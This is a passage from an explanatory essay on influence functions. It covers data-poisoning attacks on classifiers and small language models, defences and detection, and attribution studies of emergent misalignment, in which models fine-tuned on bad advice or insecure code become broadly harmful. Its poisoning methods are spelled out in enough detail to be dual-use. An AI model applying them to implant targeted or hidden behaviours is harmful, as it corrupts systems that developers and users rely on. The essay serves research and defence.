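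Editing one training image was enough to flip the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images, or 57%. With two edited images the share rose to 77%, and with ten the attack failed on only one test image. In another experiment, Koh and Liang targeted 30 photographs of the same dog at once, and editing a single training image flipped the predictions on 16 of them.

Each of the 591 attacks used its own version of the training set. One flipped prediction lowers accuracy on 600 test images by less than 0.2 percentage points, so these results do not mean that a single edit can ruin the classifier. The attacker also has to know the model and the training data, and choose the test image in advance.

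Koh and Liang attacked Inception v3, a deep image network with pretrained weights, but retrained only its top layer. This is common practice in computer vision and amounts to logistic regression on the features that the frozen layers compute. The experiment therefore stayed close to the convex case, where the influence formula predicts retraining well. Retraining one layer is also fast, which matters because the attack required retraining after each of 100 rounds of edits per test image, or up to 59,100 training runs for 591 images.

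The frozen layers also help the attacker. The gradient with respect to the pixels passes through the whole network, so the attack can look for tiny pixel changes that cause large changes in the features. In pixel space, the edits moved an image by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In feature space, they moved it by about as much as the corresponding average distance. If all layers had been free to change, the network might have learned features that made the edited image look ordinary again. The experiment does not test this, so it demonstrates an attack only on the training of the last layer.

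Koh and Liang observed that the attack moved training images in directions in which the other images varied little, which made the model overfit in those directions. They expect such attacks to be harder with more training data. The frozen layers produce 2,048 features, more than the number of training images, so the attacker had many such directions available. The most useful images to edit were ambiguous or mislabelled, because their high loss gives them a large influence. The image that flipped 16 predictions showed both a dog and a fish, and the model had given its label a probability of only 77%, the lowest in the training set.

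### Solving the stationarity condition for the data

An attacker can also choose the parameters first and then look for data that would produce them. In 2015, Mei and Zhu extended Biggio and colleagues' approach to linear and logistic regression. They measured an attack by how close it brought the model to chosen parameters, but still searched for the data by following the implicit derivative.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, avoid the derivative of θ̂ altogether. They fix target parameters θ* and require

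Σ_clean ∇θL(z, θ*) + Σ_poison ∇θL(z, θ*) = 0.

This is the stationarity condition, but with the parameters fixed and the poisoned data solved for. Because the target θ* is known, the gradients of the clean data at θ* sum to a fixed vector, and the attacker needs poisoned points whose gradients cancel it. If the loss is strictly convex, training on the combined data must then end at θ*. The search doesn't require an inverse Hessian or retraining after each step.

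In the three-point example from the first section, the fitted slope is 0.786. Suppose an attacker wants it to be 0.5. At that slope, the gradients of the clean points sum to 14 × 0.5 − 11 = −4, so the gradient of one added point (x, y), which is 0.5x² − xy, must equal 4. The points (4, 1) and (2, −1) both satisfy this equation, and refitting with either one added gives a slope of exactly 0.5.

An attacker cannot reach every target. To lower the slope to 0, the added points would have to contribute a gradient of +11. At θ = 0 a point's gradient is −xy, which is never positive if inputs and labels cannot be negative, so no number of added points is enough. In such cases, Koh and colleagues make the remaining gradient as small as possible. They found that aiming for an ambitious target and missing it sometimes caused more errors than reaching a modest one.

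For a support vector machine, the gradient of the hinge loss on a point inside the margin is −yx, which is linear in the input. So once the attacker has decided how many points to add to each class, finding them is a convex problem if the permitted region is convex. The points enter the optimality condition only through their sum, so copies of one point per class can replace a large and varied set.

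Koh and colleagues tested this KKT attack, an improved version of the gradient attack and a third method. Their attacker adds 3% to the training data and knows the clean training set, the test set and the training procedure. The defender first removes the 5% of each class that one of five filters ranks as most unusual. The best attacks still raised the error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews.

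On the spam data, the KKT attack reached an error of 22.5% and the gradient attack 18.3%, each against the filter that worked best against it. The KKT attack reached 17% in 27 seconds on two processor cores, while the gradient attack took 286 minutes with the help of a graphics processor. On the film reviews, the gradient attack was too slow to run. The KKT attack is less general, because it relies on a convex search problem and because trying out different splits between the classes quickly becomes infeasible when there are many classes.

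The gradient attack raised the error on Koh and Liang's dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but had no appreciable effect on handwritten 1s and 7s. Biggio and colleagues had done far more damage to the same kind of task with one point among a hundred, but the training set here had about 13,000 images, and filters limited where the attacker could place points. Such filters need to limit a point's distance from the class average, because otherwise an attacker can change a linear model arbitrarily.

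### Poisoning whole neural networks

Lu and colleagues tested attacks on the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 data sets. Their attacker knows the training data, the model and the training procedure, but not the test set. The attacker adds 3% to the training data. The attack uses the same gradient as Koh and Liang's and solves the linear system with conjugate gradients. Between updates, the model trains for only 20 steps instead of to convergence. A separate neural network produces all the poisoned images at once and keeps their original labels, so the attacker need not control the labelling.

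After the attack, Lu and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. The table compares the drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, with the drops caused by label flipping and by the back-gradient attack of Muñoz-González and colleagues.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Label flips | Back-gradient | Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 1.52 | 2.53 | 2.79 |
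| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 1.50 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 69.44% | 0.45 | – | 4.29 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 0.16 | – | 5.54 |

The earlier attacks barely affect the neural networks, even though one of them, the back-gradient attack, had worked on a subset of 1,000 MNIST images. That attack also took 2,153 hours on the convolutional network, compared with 75 for the new attack. The new attack has a modest effect. It roughly doubles ResNet-18's error, from about 5% to almost 11%, and more than doubles the convolutional network's error on MNIST, which was very low to begin with.

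The damage also remains when the network is trained from scratch, even though the influence formula often fails to predict the result of such training for deep networks. This may be because the attack is updated repeatedly while the model keeps training, so it doesn't rely on a single prediction from one set of parameters. Still, poisoning 3% of the data affects these networks much less than it affected the linear spam classifier, whose error rose by about 20 points.

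### From attribution to targeted edits

In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) return to Koh and Liang's idea of editing existing data, but let the whole network train. They use the small-edit formula with the EK-FAC approximation, choose the 100 training examples with the most negative influence on the target behaviour, and change them along the gradient. They assume the attacker has full access to a similar model and a representative sample of its training data. The attacker can edit a small share of the documents but controls neither their order nor any later training. In the main experiments, that model is the target itself.

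The image experiments used a small ResNet trained on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for ten epochs. Rosser and colleagues edited 100 of the images (0.2%), then restarted from the model saved after the ninth epoch and repeated only the tenth. They did this 2,000 times, once for each combination of 200 test images and ten target classes.

The probability of the target class rose every time, by 23 percentage points on average, and the share of predictions that matched the target rose from 10% to 37%. The share started at 10% because one of the ten target classes for each image was the class the model already predicted. The attack changed the prediction to the target in 547 of the other 1,800 cases, or about 30%.

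Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits matters. The attack also worked much better than replacing one training image with a copy of the test image given the target label. Replacing 100 images this way usually worked better than the attack, but anyone who looked at the data could see what the attacker wanted.

Rosser and colleagues then started retraining from earlier points in training, including from scratch. The effect generally weakened the longer the model trained on the edited data. This agrees with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that influence estimates are predictive for only a limited number of further training steps.

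Edits computed for the ResNet sometimes worked on a simpler convolutional network, and vice versa, but much less reliably. In some cases the probability of the target class rose by 20 to 50 percentage points. The published comparison shows the best result for each pair of true and target classes, so typical transfer is weaker than these results.

Language models proved harder to change. Rosser and colleagues attacked a small transformer that encrypts text by shifting each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, trying to make it use a different shift. They altered the vectors that represent the letters inside the model, which they admit a real attacker could not do. Even then, the model usually still gave the correct shift a high probability. The attack mainly raised the probability of answers that were already relatively likely.

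In another experiment, they trained a language model with 8 million parameters on 2.12 million short stories and tried to make it prefer one animal word to another, such as "cat" to "bee". They edited 100 stories, replacing about 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each, and repeated the last 1,000 training steps. The edits did not have to contain the behaviour they were meant to cause. In one story, the method removed "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive", although the goal was to make the model say "cat".

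The probabilities moved in the intended direction in most of the 90 experiments, and the target word gained more probability than other animal words did. But on average, the target word became more likely than the original at only 0.1% of the positions tested. The edited stories made up 0.16% of the 64,000 documents used in the repeated steps, but only 0.005% of the full collection. An attacker who does not control the order of the data could not be sure that the edited documents would appear so close to the end of training.

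Rosser and colleagues conclude there is no good evidence that current attacks of this kind would survive a full pretraining run or later fine-tuning. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* notes that the reliable changes are limited to image models.

### How realistic is the threat?

In all of these experiments, the researchers used public data sets and trained the target models themselves. The results show what an attacker could do with good information, but not how often anyone has or uses it. The most damaging results came from adding 3% to a linear classifier's training data. That may be feasible for a spam filter that learns from a few thousand emails, but 3% of the short stories in the Infusion experiment would be more than 60,000 documents.

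An attacker also may not need the derivative. Rosser and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2024) in which poisoning 0.001% of a language model's pretraining data implanted hidden behaviours that lasted through later alignment training. That attack adds explicit examples of the behaviour, which requires no knowledge of gradients or curvature. The derivative would mainly help an attacker whose edits must not reveal their purpose, but derivative-based edits currently have very weak effects on language models.

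These attacks may be a concern because an attacker needs only one combination of model, data and target that works, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Attackers could also use models with publicly available weights to compute edits for private models trained on similar data. Edits transferred only weakly between the two small image models, which doesn't rule this out but gives little reason to expect it to work reliably.

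### Measuring vulnerability with the same gradient

A defender can compute the attacker's gradient more easily than the attacker can, because the defender has the actual model and training data. Koh and Liang suggest using the size of this gradient to measure how vulnerable a model is to edits of its training set. If an attacker can change each coordinate of a training input by at most r, the largest rise in the loss on a query is, to first order, r times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the gradient of that loss with respect to the input.

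In the three-point example, the gradients of the loss on the test point (4, 2) with respect to the three training inputs are −0.187, −0.373 and −0.886, so the third input is the most vulnerable. If an attacker can move one input by 0.1, the predicted worst case is moving the third to the left, which raises the loss by a predicted 0.089 and by 0.093 after refitting. If the attacker can move all three inputs by 0.1 each, the predicted increase is 0.145 and refitting gives 0.158. The estimates indicate where the model is most exposed, but they are not upper limits, because the actual increase was larger than predicted in both cases.

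A small gradient does not guarantee safety either. In a support vector machine, a reserve point has a gradient of zero, but moving it across the boundary can change the classifier. The gradient also measures the effect of editing existing points, and is little guide to the effect of points that an attacker might add elsewhere. Stronger regularisation reduces the effect of a small change to any one point, but Koh and colleagues found that it can also make a model easier to poison. They explain that the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points. In a support vector machine, a point that the model cannot fit keeps its multiplier at its maximum and continues to affect the boundary.

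Other defences look for poison that is already in the data. Koh and Liang's edited images were hard to tell from the originals by eye, but their features had moved so far that Koh and Liang suggest a defender might detect the images by checking the features. *Delta-Influence* uses influence functions to trace abnormal behaviour in a trained model back to the poisoned examples that caused it. It reports that existing methods, including EK-FAC, often fail at this task, and that an attack's effects are especially hard to remove when the defender has identified only a few of the affected examples.

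## What do explanations built on the derivative show?

An explanation built on the influence function identifies the training examples a prediction depended on and estimates how the prediction would change if those examples had more or less weight in training. It does not describe the computation inside the model, such as which parts of an image the model responded to.

A claim that a prediction depended on certain training examples can be wrong even if the examples look convincing. A photograph of a fish seems a good reason for the prediction "fish" whether or not the prediction depended on it. To test the claim, we can change the examples, retrain, and see whether the prediction changes as expected. We can also check whether a simpler measure finds the same examples. An obvious choice is gradient similarity, the inner product of the query's gradient and the training example's gradient,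 which leaves out the inverse Hessian. It estimates the effect of taking one more gradient step on the example, but not the effect of retraining to a new minimum.

### Dogs and fish

Koh and Liang compared an Inception network with only its top layer trained and a support vector machine with an RBF kernel. Both were trained on the 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish from their attack. They chose a test image of a fish that both models classified correctly and computed the influence of every training image on it, using the smoothed hinge for the support vector machine.

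For the support vector machine, influence decreased with distance in pixel space, and distant images had almost none. Nearby images of fish were mostly helpful, and nearby images of dogs were mostly harmful. An RBF kernel also decreases with distance, so a search for the nearest images would have given much the same explanation.

For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. The two most helpful training images showed the same distinctive clownfish features as the test image. Both dogs and fish could be helpful or harmful, and some of the most helpful images were dogs whose features in the model were very different from those of the test fish. Gradient similarity could not have identified these dogs as helpful, because the features from Inception's frozen layers are never negative. Without the inverse Hessian, every dog would count as harmful, just as every 1 did when the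 test image was a 7.

Koh and Liang make the comparison on a single test image and give no retraining results for it. For Inception, they train only a logistic regression, and the formula usually ranks the effects of removing training points well for that kind of model.

### Four children among 20,000 patients

Koh and Liang also created an error whose cause they knew. They trained a logistic regression with 127 features on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not returned, which left four children, three of whom had. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

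Influence revealed the problem, but the model's parameters did not, because 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not returned was helpful to that prediction, and the other three were harmful. The derivative with respect to the inputs also showed that the child feature contributed significantly to these influences.

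The inverse Hessian probably mattered a lot here. With a logistic loss, each patient who has a yes-or-no feature adds at most 0.25 to the curvature for that feature, and the other patients add nothing. With four such patients among 20,000, the average curvature is at most 0.00005, compared with 0.125 for a feature that half the patients have. Regularisation narrows this gap, but the inverse Hessian still gives much more weight to a rare shared feature. In a plain inner product, being a child would count no more than any other yes-or-no feature.

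However, the four children only partly explain the errors, which arose because 20 other children were missing from the training set. An influence function cannot rank missing examples. If someone deleted the four, nothing in the data would lead a regularised model to treat children differently from adults, but the model would still have learned nothing about children.

### Finding flipped labels

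In another experiment, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10% of 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam data. They simulated a person who checks emails in a chosen order and corrects any wrong label. To set the order without using test data, they computed each email's influence on its own loss, which approximates how much worse the model would do on that email if the email were left out of training.

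In 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking the emails in this order found the errors and restored test accuracy with fewer checks than checking them at random or starting with those with the highest loss. Koh and Liang plot the results but give no numbers for the size of the advantage. The test does include an intervention, since they corrected the selected labels, retrained the model and measured its accuracy.

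For logistic regression, ignoring regularisation, the size of an email's influence on itself is its squared residual times xᵀH⁻¹x. Ranking emails by the residual alone would give the same order as ranking them by the loss, so the advantage over the loss comes from the second factor. This factor is larger for emails with unusual combinations of words, which the rest of the data do little to constrain. Koh and Liang did not compare the ranking by self-influence with a ranking by gradient length, so the experiment does not separate the contribution of the inverse Hessian from that of the gradient.

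### Reading the top of the list

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. They approximated the curvature with EK-FAC and searched for the training passages that most influenced a given query text. For small models, these passages often shared words with the query, while for larger models they were more likely to share only its theme. Influence fell almost to zero when a passage contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order.

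Grosse and colleagues drew these conclusions largely from reading the highest-ranked passages. They checked their influence estimates on smaller models, comparing them with the proximal Bregman response function instead of the results of ordinary retraining. They did not retrain the large models without the passages, so the study shows which passages score highest but not how the models would have behaved without them.

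Other studies looked for training texts that state a particular fact, which makes a wrong answer easier to recognise. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes their results, which were poor. Ruis and colleagues used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. Two other studies found that influence-based methods did worse than BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight.

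A text that states a fact need not be the reason a model gets the fact right, though. The model may have learned the fact from other texts or guessed it, and in that case ranking this text low is not a mistake.

### Training with and without a property

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models in pairs to find out what a model learned from which data. They chose a property, such as the use of reflexive pronouns, and removed every sentence in which they could detect it. They trained one model on the full corpus and the other on the filtered corpus. Both models started from the same initial parameters but saw the data in different orders.

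Their test consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They kept the pairs for which the full model preferred the correct sentence and the filtered model did not. For each pair, they ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, and measured precision as the share of the top ten that had the property.

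They compared three approximations. GradSim uses gradient similarity without curvature, TrackStar replaces the Hessian with averages of products of compressed gradients, and K-FAC uses the Kronecker approximation. All three divide each vector by its length, so making a sentence's gradient ten times as large doesn't change its score. None of the scores is therefore the derivative, and the comparison shows only whether curvature helps find the right directions.

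The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For the largest corpus, the results were:

| Property | Accuracy, full and filtered | Pairs lost and gained through filtering | GradSim precision | TrackStar precision | K-FAC precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "all cars" | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69, 1 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33, 1 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
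| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191, 49 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354, 103 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

Gradient similarity alone (GradSim) already finds much of the relevant data, though K-FAC's curvature raises precision by 9 to 18 percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues describe GradSim as consistently the weakest method, but it does more than twice as well as TrackStar on questions with "which".

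BM25 matched the best influence method on these questions and did worse on the first two properties in the table. It scored 100% on reflexives, largely because of the design. "Himself" and "herself" are the only difference between the two sentences, and the filter also defined the property by such word forms. K-FAC's correct finds were also mostly literal matches, with 79% to 99% of them, depending on the property, containing the same item as the query rather than another word of the same kind.

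Many of the other sentences in K-FAC's top ten contained part of the pattern. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" might help the model learn to match the pronoun to the boy. Sindlinger and colleagues regard such sentences as indirectly relevant, which is plausible, but they did not retrain the model without them to test this. The results from the filtered model show that the sentences with the property mattered as a group, but not whether the ten highest-ranked sentences mattered more than others.

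Some of the pairs may also be poor tests. Filtering for reflexives made the model lose 354 pairs but gain 103, and the missing sentences can hardly explain the gains. Each model was trained only once, and the data order differed, so some of the losses are probably accidental too. Precision is highest for the property with the lowest ratio of gains to losses and lowest for reflexives, where that ratio is highest. Four properties are too few to establish a connection, but low precision may be partly due to pairs that did not depend on the removed data.

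### Facts

The same problem is larger for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names that appear together in at least ten sentences. They counted a fact as learned if the model ranked the right answer first in three differently worded versions of the statement. The full model had learned 659 facts by this standard.

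For each of these facts, Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that contained both names, and those that contained only one unless that name was too common. The model trained on the filtered data still got 398 of the 659 facts right. It got the other 261 wrong, but correctly answered 158 that the full model had got wrong. They suggest that removing sentences about one answer can help with other questions. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model may be less likely to give it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

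For the 261 lost facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. For a similar model trained on the general corpus, the figure was 35%. TrackStar did best here, with K-FAC close behind. Two-thirds of the sentences that K-FAC ranked highest for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the names. A sentence that mentions only Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a city, so it may have influenced the model even though it would be a poor source to cite for the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

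Some of the high rankings come from the scoring method. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by the gradient's length, which gives a name more weight in a very short sentence.

A more faithful calculation might not solve these problems. In a small check on the grammatical properties, with 16 pairs for each, computing the scores without first compressing the training gradients changed the rankings considerably but did not give the best precision for any property.

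### Asking about a concept instead of a text

Harmful behaviour can take many forms, whereas grammar and facts have recognisable words. Someone who tries to learn why a model became harmful by computing influence on a single harmful answer may therefore find training texts that share the answer's topic but not its harmfulness.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore change the query. They take a vector v, a direction in the model's internal activations that is associated with a trait such as "evil", and measure how far the activations a(x) on a text x point in that direction. With f_v(x) = v·a(x), the influence of a training example z is

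−∇θf_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇θL(z, θ̂).

(Their printed version omits the minus sign.) The inverse Hessian and the training gradient are the same as before.

They tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, also becomes harmful on unrelated subjects. They used four data sets, each half harmless and half bad: opinions, medical advice, code and maths solutions. They ranked the examples by influence, using EK-FAC to approximate the curvature, then removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked examples and fine-tuned the model again. Another language model judged how "evil" its answers were.

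Removing the top-ranked examples made the model substantially less evil on all four data sets, and training only on the top 10–20% often made it more evil than training on everything. Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions did. These results support the ranking of groups of examples, but not the predicted size of any one example's effect.

Kowal and colleagues also simplify the formula to get scores that take less compute. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and remove the terms that relate changes in parameters to changes in activations. They then replace the loss gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer. If they also drop the activations on the model's own answer, the score becomes v·a(z), which they call the Vector Filter. It measures only how strongly an example already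 activates the concept, not how training changes the parameters.

The Vector Filter scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the curvature. But the Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the maths mistakes, which look nothing like evil answers. A score that takes training into account was more reliable on those examples.

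The Vector Filter, which does not need the derivative, did best overall on real conversations between people and assistants. Fine-tuning on all of the conversations raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil score of 0.8.

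### Which bad advice does the damage?

Half the examples in those four data sets were harmless, so a good filter for harmful text could also have made the models safer. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used only harmful examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to about 45% of samples from a set of general questions.

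For the query, they generated ten answers to each question and had a judge score them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its score was above or below the average for that question. This largely cancels out what the answers have in common, such as being in English or giving advice. They computed influence scores both with EK-FAC and with the cosine similarity of gradients, which ignores curvature.

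Removing a random 20% of the advice hardly changed the model. Removing the 20% with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The results for each filter come from 12 retraining runs with different starting points and data orders, so chance affects them less than it would affect a single run.

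Filtering by WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, had less effect. Removing the examples it scored as most harmful made no significant difference, and removing those it scored as least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. In a separate test with equal amounts of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, better than EK-FAC did, but filtering by EK-FAC changed the model's behaviour at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. Influence therefore contains information about an example's effect that a judgement of its content does not.

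The ranking was also informative between its extremes. When Paulo and colleagues divided the advice into ten equal groups by influence and trained a model on each, the models generally became more misaligned as the influence increased. Even training on the least influential 20% produced a misaligned model, although it also gave bad career advice less often, slightly under 80% of the time instead of about 95%. The scores therefore partly measure how strongly an example teaches the narrow task itself.

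EK-FAC did only slightly better than cosine similarity. Retraining therefore confirms that the ranking is useful, but gives little evidence that the inverse Hessian is the reason. The contrast between good and bad answers in the query may matter more. In Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, too, subtracting the influence on the incorrect sentence was essential for two of the four grammatical properties.

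Paulo and colleagues repeated the filtering with cosine similarity on Qwen and Llama models. Scores from one model helped somewhat in filtering data for another, but filtering worked best with scores from the model being retrained. The most influential examples differed between models, so a high score depends on the model as well as the advice.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares the effects of deleting, giving more weight to and rewriting the same influential examples. One score predicts the effect of both deleting an example and giving it more weight, because these are opposite changes. The effect of rewriting also depends on the new version, so the old version's score can predict it poorly. For example, deleting an example that a logistic regression already fits almost perfectly changes the parameters little, but flipping its label can change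 them a lot.
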